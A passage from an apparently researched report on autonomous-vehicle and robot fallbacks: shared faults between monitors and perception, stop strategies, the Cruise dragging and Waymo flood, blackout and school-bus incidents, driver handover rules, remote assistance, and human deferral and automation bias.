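| Faults that blind both | Monitor catches 95% of the rest | Monitor catches 99% of the rest | Monitor catches all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | 100,000 | no uncaught mistakes |
| 1% | 16,800 | 50,300 | 100,000 |
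| 10% | 6,900 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

If 10 per cent of faults are shared, a monitor that catches every other fault reaches only 10,000 hours. Halving the shared faults while keeping the original monitor gives slightly more, about 10,300 hours. Once a monitor is fairly good, separating it from the system it checks can help more than making it more accurate.

The correction applies only if developers measured the 95 per cent on faults that left the monitor untouched. Many tests use only such faults. In both studies of Perception Simplex, the researchers disabled the learned software's detection of the obstacle and left the safety layer's lidar data intact. The 2026 study explicitly assumes that no sensor fails. These tests show that the safety layer works when its data is intact, but they can't show how often the same fault would disable both layers.

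Bansal and colleagues analyse shared faults in software. They prove that the safety layer's guarantee still holds when it uses a learned component's output, provided that component and the learned obstacle detector don't feed into each other. If the safety layer uses the output of an earlier stage that also feeds the detector, one fault can cause errors in both and the guarantee no longer holds. In their design, lane detection and the obstacle detector don't feed into each other, but they use the same sensors, so glare could still disrupt both at once.

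Running two copies of the same software doesn't help, since both make the same mistake on the same image. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about shared failures in digital reactor controls is a fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. Canadian rules also require a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

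To be separate from the main controller, a car's backup would need its own sensor, computer, power supply and connection to the brakes. Otherwise a blown fuse could disable both. Radar would add more protection than a second camera, because the same fog would obscure the view of both cameras.

Extra hardware adds cost and weight, which matters most on a small drone. It also introduces new faults and false alarms. Separate sensors are still exposed to the same weather and road conditions, and a single collision can damage several of them. Developers therefore have to estimate how likely the sensors are to fail together instead of assuming they never will.

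The fallback may also need the perception that has just failed, like the earlier car that hit a deer and could no longer check the shoulder. Sinha and colleagues' method reduces this problem by choosing the route beforehand, but a cyclist may enter the shoulder after the car plans its route. A small radar that watches only the shoulder could check for this in the few seconds after planning.

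## Stopping: when it is safe and when it causes harm

Fallbacks for road vehicles usually end in a stop. A stationary car can't run anyone over, but other vehicles can run into it, and it can block a lane that an ambulance needs. The danger depends on where the car stops, how hard it brakes and whether it moves again afterwards.

### Four ways for a car to stop

A car that can't finish its trip can brake hard in its lane, stop gently in its lane, pull over to the shoulder, or leave the road for somewhere like a car park. The better stopping places generally demand more of its perception:

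| Way of stopping | What the car still has to perceive | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking in lane | Its own speed and the direction of the lane | Drivers and motorcyclists close behind |
| Gentle stop in lane | The lane and a longer stretch of free road ahead | Anyone ahead whom the car has missed, then its own passengers while it stands in traffic |
| Shoulder | Also gaps in the neighbouring lanes, the road edge and anything on the shoulder | Cyclists, people beside broken-down cars, and passengers who get out |
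| Leaving the road | Nearly everything that normal driving requires | Everyone along the route |

A car braking from 110 km/h at 6 m/s² stops in 78 metres and 5 seconds, while at 2 m/s² it takes 233 metres and 15 seconds. The gentler stop gives drivers behind much more time to react, but it needs three times as much clear road ahead. A car whose front camera has just failed may be unable to check that the road is clear.

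Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ranked faults by the kind of stop they still allowed, according to an accident investigation it published (Cruise, 2024). With a minor fault in a safety system, the car finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. A worse fault made it pull over. If part of the main driving system failed, a backup slowed the car gradually and steered it clear of places such as intersections. If the whole main system failed, the car stopped quickly in its lane, which was the most exposed of these stops and came when the car was least able to judge whether the lane was safe.

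Sometimes stopping in the lane is the right choice. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium cites a flooded road, a broken axle and a swarm of insects that disables several sensors at once. A car that loses power in stop-and-go traffic may also drain its reserve battery before it can reach the side of the road. The consortium concludes that a car should be able to make a controlled stop at any point in its trip, and that whatever holds it still afterwards should work without power.

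According to Kröger and Brettin's *Automated vehicles* (2026), regulations and standards cover the stop in some detail but contain little about what should happen afterwards. A car stopped in a motorway lane should usually move to the shoulder. But moving it creates new dangers, because a remote operator's connection may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may expect it to stay put. On a city street, differences in speed are smaller and stopped cars are common, so waiting is less dangerous.

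In some situations, staying and moving are both unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car shouldn't drive at all where its fallback would leave it in such a situation, even if it can handle normal driving there. They based this on worked scenarios and didn't measure the risks, but the logic is sound. Applied strictly, the rule would keep driverless cars out of many tunnels and off many bridges without shoulders.

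### Machines that cannot simply halt

A drone that cuts its motors 30 metres up hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at nearly 90 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering is the closest it can come to stopping, but this drains the battery and requires a position estimate. If it has lost that estimate and can only hold its height and stay level, a 5 m/s wind can carry it up to 300 metres in a minute. Landing is safe only if the ground below is clear, and the drone may need its camera to check that.

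A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback is to fly on with simpler controls until it reaches a place to land. If the nearest runway is 20 minutes away, those controls have to work for at least 20 minutes. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault, and fail-safe if it only has to reach a safe state.

Stopping a robot arm can cause harm even if the arm holds still. Many electric arms have spring-loaded brakes that clamp the joints when the power goes off, but a suction gripper drops its load when the vacuum fails. An arm carrying a heavy casting over a walkway therefore needs a gripper that holds on without power. Freezing can also prolong an injury. If the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table, the hand stays trapped until somebody moves the joints. A two-legged robot, by contrast, falls over when its motors lose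 power.

### Stop categories for industrial machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once, and brakes or friction stop the machine | The power switch and any brakes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then their power goes off | The controller and motors, until the machine is at rest |
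| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and keep their power | The controller and motors, for as long as the stop lasts |

A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the controller, so it suits a machine whose controller has malfunctioned. But each joint of an arm may coast until its brake engages, so the tool can leave its planned path and hit something nearby. A category 1 stop can keep the arm on its path. An emergency stop button must trigger one of these two kinds of stop.

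A category 2 stop is useful for a robot that pauses whenever someone comes close, because the robot can resume work immediately. The motors still have power, so a separate safety function has to check that the arm stays still and cut the power if it moves.

A perception failure usually leaves the motors and their controller intact, so an arm that loses its camera can still brake along its planned path. Cutting power immediately would give up that control for little benefit. The difference is greater for a drone, because hovering resembles a category 2 stop, while a category 0 stop makes it fall.

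### The Cruise accident

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. The light turned green and both set off. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian was crossing against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

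Cruise hired a law firm to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for the Nissan and the pedestrian could collide, but the software does not consider this |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
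| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to slow |
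| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi moved off because its software misread the collision, in four steps:

1. The car detected an impact. To work out where the impact had occurred, the software used the positions of objects it had tracked just before.
2. The lidar sensors that supplied these positions could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the car's side instead of in front of it.
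3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose to pull over out of traffic.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. But its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software drove on to find another place.

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body's resistance made the wheels turn at different speeds. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). She survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the car came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs.

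Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The pullover was a fallback that ran as designed on wrong information about the scene, much like the shared faults in the previous section. The important error was in the pedestrian's position. Better classification alone wouldn't have helped, because after a collision the software treats everything except a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

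The first impact is more disputed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her, would have been early enough. Koopman also points out that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking through its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived.

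There is much less disagreement about the second movement. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that after a collision a car shouldn't move until it's clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that a remote assistant should look first. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have blocked one lane of a city street a little longer. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise to clear lanes so quickly.

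Kröger and Brettin report that EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. This rule might not have prevented the dragging, because Cruise's software had not finished bringing the car to a minimal risk condition when the car first stopped. A rule against moving after an unexplained impact would have applied.

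On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The law firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first briefings. Staff played or tried to play the full video for officials but mostly didn't point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. In November, Cruise recalled the collision software, which affected 950 units according to NHTSA. NHTSA quoted Cruise as saying that a car with the defect might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

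### Why stops go wrong

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected 11 publicly documented problems with driverless vehicles and sorted them by the part of the system that failed. "Control" covers carrying out a movement and responding to outside intervention, and an incident can have two causes:

| Type of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Perception only | 1 |
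| Planning only | 1 |
| Control only | 2 |
| Perception and planning | 2 |
| Perception and control | 2 |
| Planning and control | 3 |

Perception played a part in five of the 11. In the other six, the researchers blamed only planning or control, so better object detection might not have helped. In one of those six, several robotaxis in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as their safety rules required, but partly blocked traffic and a ramp. In another, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and couldn't clear the road.

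The classification usefully lists possible causes but is weak evidence of how common each one is. Tandon and colleagues call their sample small, and they worked from news reports, public hearings and official filings, without data from the vehicles. Several entries describe repeated complaints instead of one event, one concerns a delivery robot, and two concern cars that drove on when they should have stopped. Tandon and colleagues also attribute the extra harm in the Cruise accident to a sudden stop, whereas Exponent's timeline shows that the car caused it by moving again.

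Their main proposal is that driverless cars should recognise people with authority over traffic and follow their instructions. In March 2026 a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. Emergency workers had to move the car themselves, whereas a police officer can wave a human driver out of the way in seconds.

### Flooded streets in San Francisco

On the morning of November 18, 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo robotaxi stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. It was one of several robotaxis that caused traffic jams that day, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

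The robotaxi was probably right to stop short of the water rather than drive in. In an earlier incident, a passenger escaped through the window of a Waymo that had entered floodwater. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that after several such incidents Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted its service in severe weather. But once the robotaxi had stopped, it had no good way to get clear, whereas a human driver at the edge of the flood could have reversed, turned round or used the remaining lane.

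Waymo tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Some cars were already stuck by then. The company agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of the next storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). That pause began at 4 a.m. on November 23 with no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

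Keeping cars off the road prevents them from getting stuck there, though people then have to travel some other way. It works for dangers that forecasters can predict, such as storms and high tides. It couldn't have prevented the jams during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, which came without warning.

### Needless braking

A car can also stop or slow down for a danger that isn't there. In 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking that covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed the inquiry on July 2, 2026, citing the low hazard to drivers and a substantial fall in incidents, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had 300 reports when it opened the inquiry. It received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the inquiry closed. In early 2022, Tesla had released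 software updates to address the problem.

The first figure may cover more than one year, and drivers may stop reporting a fault they have got used to. Even so, 19 reports a year from 695,000 cars is about one for every 37,000 cars. NHTSA also found that the cars kept their lane position and that the gap to the vehicle behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision.

A full emergency stop carries a much higher risk of a rear-end collision than brief braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 110 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, the gap shrinks from 31 to 29 metres before the driver behind responds. If it brakes at 6 m/s² to a standstill, the second car hits it about four seconds after the braking starts, going 32 km/h faster than the car in front, even if the second driver brakes just as hard.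 With a two-second gap, the second driver would stop in time.

Cruise's robotaxis had a more dangerous form of the problem. They could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). The software sometimes mispredicted the follower's path, or the sensors became less precise at such close range. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be connected with the braking and recalled the software on all 1,194 of its vehicles. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and had argued that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers. That may be true, but a low overall rate is less reassuring if the braking tends to happen when somebody is close behind.

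The Tesla result therefore supports a mild first response to weak evidence, particularly when another vehicle is following closely, but it doesn't show that false alarms are harmless. A car that can reliably detect traffic behind it could brake harder when there is none.

### Where stopping is the better default

One reason to stop by default is that a stationary car has no kinetic energy, whereas a two-tonne car carries about 190 kilojoules at 50 km/h and 70 at 30 km/h. Stopping in the lane also requires less perception than any manoeuvre to get clear of traffic, and it gives people time to find out what went wrong. These advantages are greatest in slow traffic, with pedestrians nearby, or after a collision that the software can't explain. All three conditions applied to the Cruise car, and each was a reason for it to stay where it was.

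On a fast road, the same reasoning can favour moving. The severity of a rear-end crash depends on the difference in speed between the vehicles. Traffic at 110 km/h approaches a stationary car at 110 km/h, but approaches a car moving at 60 km/h at only 50 km/h, so a crash between the same two vehicles would release about a fifth as much energy. If the car can still follow its lane reliably, driving slowly to the next exit may be safer than stopping in traffic, especially beyond a bend or in fog, where other drivers would see a stopped car late. If it can no longer detect the lane, stopping is probably safer.

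A stopped car can also harm people far away by delaying an ambulance or a fire engine. Its passengers may have to choose between sitting in a live lane and walking through traffic. Other vehicles can pass one stopped car on a wide street, but these harms grow quickly when many cars stop for the same reason, since ten can block a narrow neighbourhood. Kröger and Brettin note that even a shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from one fleet.

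Maxwell reports that Waymo told CNN such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is plausible, but the average ride isn't the best measure, because a blocked road does the most damage during a flood or a shooting, when stops are also more likely. Tandon and colleagues found that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently, so nobody can yet compare the minutes that ambulances lose with the crashes that cautious stopping prevents.

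A car should avoid stopping in some places, such as a railway crossing or the exit of a fire station. It should enter them only when there is room to stop on the far side, as careful human drivers do. Developers can mark these places on the map, but the fallback then depends on the map being correct, and the map was wrong in the Cruise accident.

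## Asking a driver or a remote operator

Many stops in traffic would be unnecessary if a person could resolve the uncertainty that caused them. Someone on board can take over, or a remote assistant can advise the car. A driver who takes over needs time to look up and understand the traffic. A remote assistant may need to answer only one question, such as whether a traffic light is working, but the car may have no way to check the answer before acting on it.

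### Handing control back to the driver

At level 2 the driver has to take over at once, with or without a warning, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's warnings come too late. At level 3 the driver may look away from the road, so the system has to give notice. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out how this works for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record (2020). It first limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safer stopping place.

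A handover under the 2023 version goes like this:

1. The system detects that it will have to stop driving. If it knows of the reason in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must alert the driver early enough that it could still stop the car beforehand. If the reason is unexpected, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a fault, it alerts the driver as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down but normally may not stop, and it switches off any film or game on the car's own screens.
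3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more insistent and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
4. The driver takes hold of the steering wheel. The system checks that the driver is attentive, for instance by confirming that they are looking at the road, and then switches off.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to stop by itself, with its hazard lights on and normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may do this ten seconds after the first alert at the earliest, or immediately after a severe failure.

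At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The alert for a motorway exit therefore has to come more than half a kilometre before it. Car sensors can rarely identify an obstacle that far away, so the system can't rely on a handover when it is unsure about an object in the lane. The regulation requires the system itself to brake or swerve when a collision is imminent.

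The car also has to check throughout the trip that somebody could take over. It must alert the driver if they leave the seat for more than a second or undo the belt. It must find at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in every 30-second period.

### How quickly and how well drivers take over

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 83 metres. But the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the alert included a sound or vibration, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

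The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but an average shows little about how long they take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no urgency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. In both cases the slowest took more than 20 seconds, by which time their cars could already have begun to stop under the UN regulation.

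Drivers who take over quickly may still drive badly. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues alerted some drivers seven seconds before an obstacle and others five. The drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels over a kilometre. Most studies count the takeover as the moment the driver grips the wheel, but the driver may not have good control of the car until later. Slowing down as soon as the alert starts, which the UN regulation allows, gives the driver more time and makes early mistakes less severe.

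### What happens during a remote request

Robotaxis have no driver to alert, so their developers employ remote assistants. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Their replies describe broadly similar procedures. One of them, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), is about driverless trucks.

The vehicle's software normally starts the exchange. According to Waymo's letter, its software contacts agents when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed on its own, so the agents don't watch the cars and wait for trouble. When a Motional robotaxi encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops, then sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan.

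At Waymo, the request goes to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question. The information agents receive varies by company. Zoox gives its agents the vehicle's view, sound and next action. Motional's agents get the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin.

A remote agent may answer a question, approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path. Some of Waymo's requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. While a request is open, the car keeps driving or waits. Waymo's software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies.

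Every company says its vehicles can refuse advice. Waymo's software compares a suggested path with current conditions, and in one of the company's videos a car waits for a cyclist to pass before following an agent's route. Interiano wrote that if no answer comes, an Aurora truck should still be able to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that permits remote driving, in which a person steers the car from a distance. As a last resort, a Tesla operator can take control of a stopped or nearly stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February Waymo had used it only in training.

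### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, collected the companies' figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent:

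| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora | not given | not given |
| Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's office argues that these delays could leave an agent with outdated information, and criticises Waymo for using overseas staff. But network delay is a small part of the wait, because the agent also has to read the scene and enter a reply. Waymo says only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra tenth of a second that a signal from the Philippines takes, and 69 metres in five seconds. Latency matters much more when somebody is steering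 remotely. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, so Tesla's missing figure is the most serious gap in the table.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it is of little use in judging performance, since many requests are precautionary. Motional gave no total but said that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026.

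Staffing figures aren't enough to work out how many requests the vehicles make. If 70 agents spent 30 seconds on each request and never paused, they could answer 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles that Waymo's fleet drove at the time. The true figure could be a hundredth of that. Waymo reasonably argues that a raw count would mix questions about litter with questions about children. However, Markey also asked how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would avoid the problem, but Waymo withheld it too.

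### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi and the car behind it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

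The car in Austin responded correctly at first, then committed a traffic violation because it followed the remote agent's answer. Its ability to refuse advice didn't help, because the agent supplied the fact the software was unsure about, and the software had little basis for rejecting the answer. That ability works well when an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist.

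The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March, doesn't explain the agent's mistake. Markey's office suggested that an outdated image or the agent's lack of a US driving licence might have caused it. The agent's location rules out overseas staffing as a cause.

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and set off again too early. A change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour had made it treat the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations and had updated every car by November 17, 2025. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo refused the district's request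 to suspend service during school bus hours, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and also that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. The recall dealt with cars that started moving because of their own software's reasoning. An agent's wrong answer is a separate cause that a better planner alone wouldn't remove.

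In Austin, a wrong "no" sent an empty car past children getting on a bus, while a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. A company could therefore act on one agent's "yes" but require two agents to agree on a "no". If each agent wrongly answered "no" for 1 per cent of active buses, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same bus once in 10,000 cases. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear image tend to make the same mistake.

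### When every car needs help at once

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Requests came in faster than agents could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and paused the service.

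The company hasn't published the number of requests, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any requests wait. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes for an agent. If arrivals then fall back to 100 a minute, the queue takes another 15 minutes to clear.

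A company that staffs for an average day won't have enough remote operators when one event makes hundreds of cars request help with the same problem. But because the cars all need the same fact, somebody can confirm once that the power is out in a district, and the company can send that information to every car there. Waymo's update after the blackout gives cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

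The threshold for requesting help should also depend on the length of the queue. Chow's rule sets that threshold at D/E, the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. On an ordinary day, D is a few seconds of waiting. In the example, it is four minutes in a blocked lane, so the threshold should be many times higher. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. A rule that suited a fleet of that size could cause a traffic jam as the fleet grows.

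In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor handling of requests across the industry can make delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would. Photographs of the jams show some robotaxis blocking others, and a first-come, first-served queue might help the trapped cars before the one trapping them. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice has reached a minimal risk condition. He argues that if it pauses where a human driver wouldn't, level 3 may describe it better than level 4.

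### Why people miss what the machine misses

Even a person with plenty of time may be a poor check on a machine because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for oneself. This bias leads people to overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, or to follow the system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of the important events. Students with an aid had the same instruments, but noticed only 59 per cent of those events when the aid failed to point them out.

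Rare problems are also harder to spot than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans:

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Reviewers therefore miss a larger share of dangerous mistakes as the software improves. If a developer cuts such mistakes from 10 to 1 per cent of reviewed cases, and reviewers behave as in this experiment, the mistakes they miss fall from 1.6 to 0.3 per cent of reviewed cases. The system is still much safer, but the improvement is about fivefold instead of tenfold. Airports counter the effect by inserting fake images of weapons among the scans of real bags, and developers could do the same with recorded traffic scenes.

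Rarity may have played a part in Austin, if most buses that agents see in such prompts are parked. The NTSB has published nothing on this.

### Referring the right cases

A reject option normally refers the cases in which the software is least sure. This can be wasteful, because the person may be no better at those cases. Learning to defer takes both into account and refers a case only when the human is likelier to be right. Here is an invented comparison between a rule that refers anything below 70 per cent confidence and one that refers a case if the person's advantage is at least five percentage points:

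| Situation | Software right | Person right | Confidence rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic light | 97% | 98% | decide alone | decide alone |
| Police officer waving traffic through | 60% | 95% | refer | refer |
| Distant stop arm in glare | 55% | 50% | refer | don't refer |

In the last case neither can tell, so the car should stay cautious and look again from closer up. Robots that ask people for help face the same choice.

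In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a network with an extra output, "refer", that passes the example to a person. Each training example includes the correct label and a person's answer. Training rewards the network for choosing "refer" when the person was right, so it learns where people do better.

A simpler version refers every case whose score falls between two limits to a person. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) applied it to software that decides whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. They tried many pairs of limits and chose the pair with the highest accuracy for an acceptable number of referrals. The software was right on 97.8 per cent of the images it classified itself and 57.7 per cent of those it referred. People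 would have to review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000.

Both methods estimate human accuracy from people who worked alone. But people may answer differently once they know that a machine referred the case to them.

### What to tell the person who decides

Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people recruited online. Each person labelled 80 images that the software had referred, chosen so that the software's own answer was wrong on half of them. Every image came with one of four messages. The first two figures below are published, and the last two follow from published averages:

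| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The software has deferred | 61.9% |
| The software's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the software had deferred but not what it had predicted. The researchers suspect that the message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder.

Showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People who saw only a wrong prediction got 41.9 per cent of those images right, which is worse than chance. The researchers attribute the imbalance to people and software finding the same images hard. When the software was right, most people would have been right without it, so its prediction could correct few answers.

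The volunteers had little training, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral. The results are still a reason for caution about remote assistance at Motional and May Mobility, where the vehicle can send a proposed plan for the agent to approve. This saves time, but it shows the agent the machine's guess when that guess is least reliable. People can also answer wrongly without seeing a guess, as happened in Austin, where the prompt was a plain question.

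Even with the best message, people were wrong on 38 per cent of the images. Individual volunteers had been right about 96 per cent of the time on an earlier, more ordinary selection. A developer who used the 96 per cent figure to predict how well people would handle referred cases would greatly overestimate their accuracy.

### A correct review that came too late

A human check can also fail even when the reviewer is right. On the evening of October 20, 2025, gun-detection software connected to the cameras of Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding an empty crisp packet. The school district's safety department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after finding no weapon. The principal, who didn't know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.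 Armed officers handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon.

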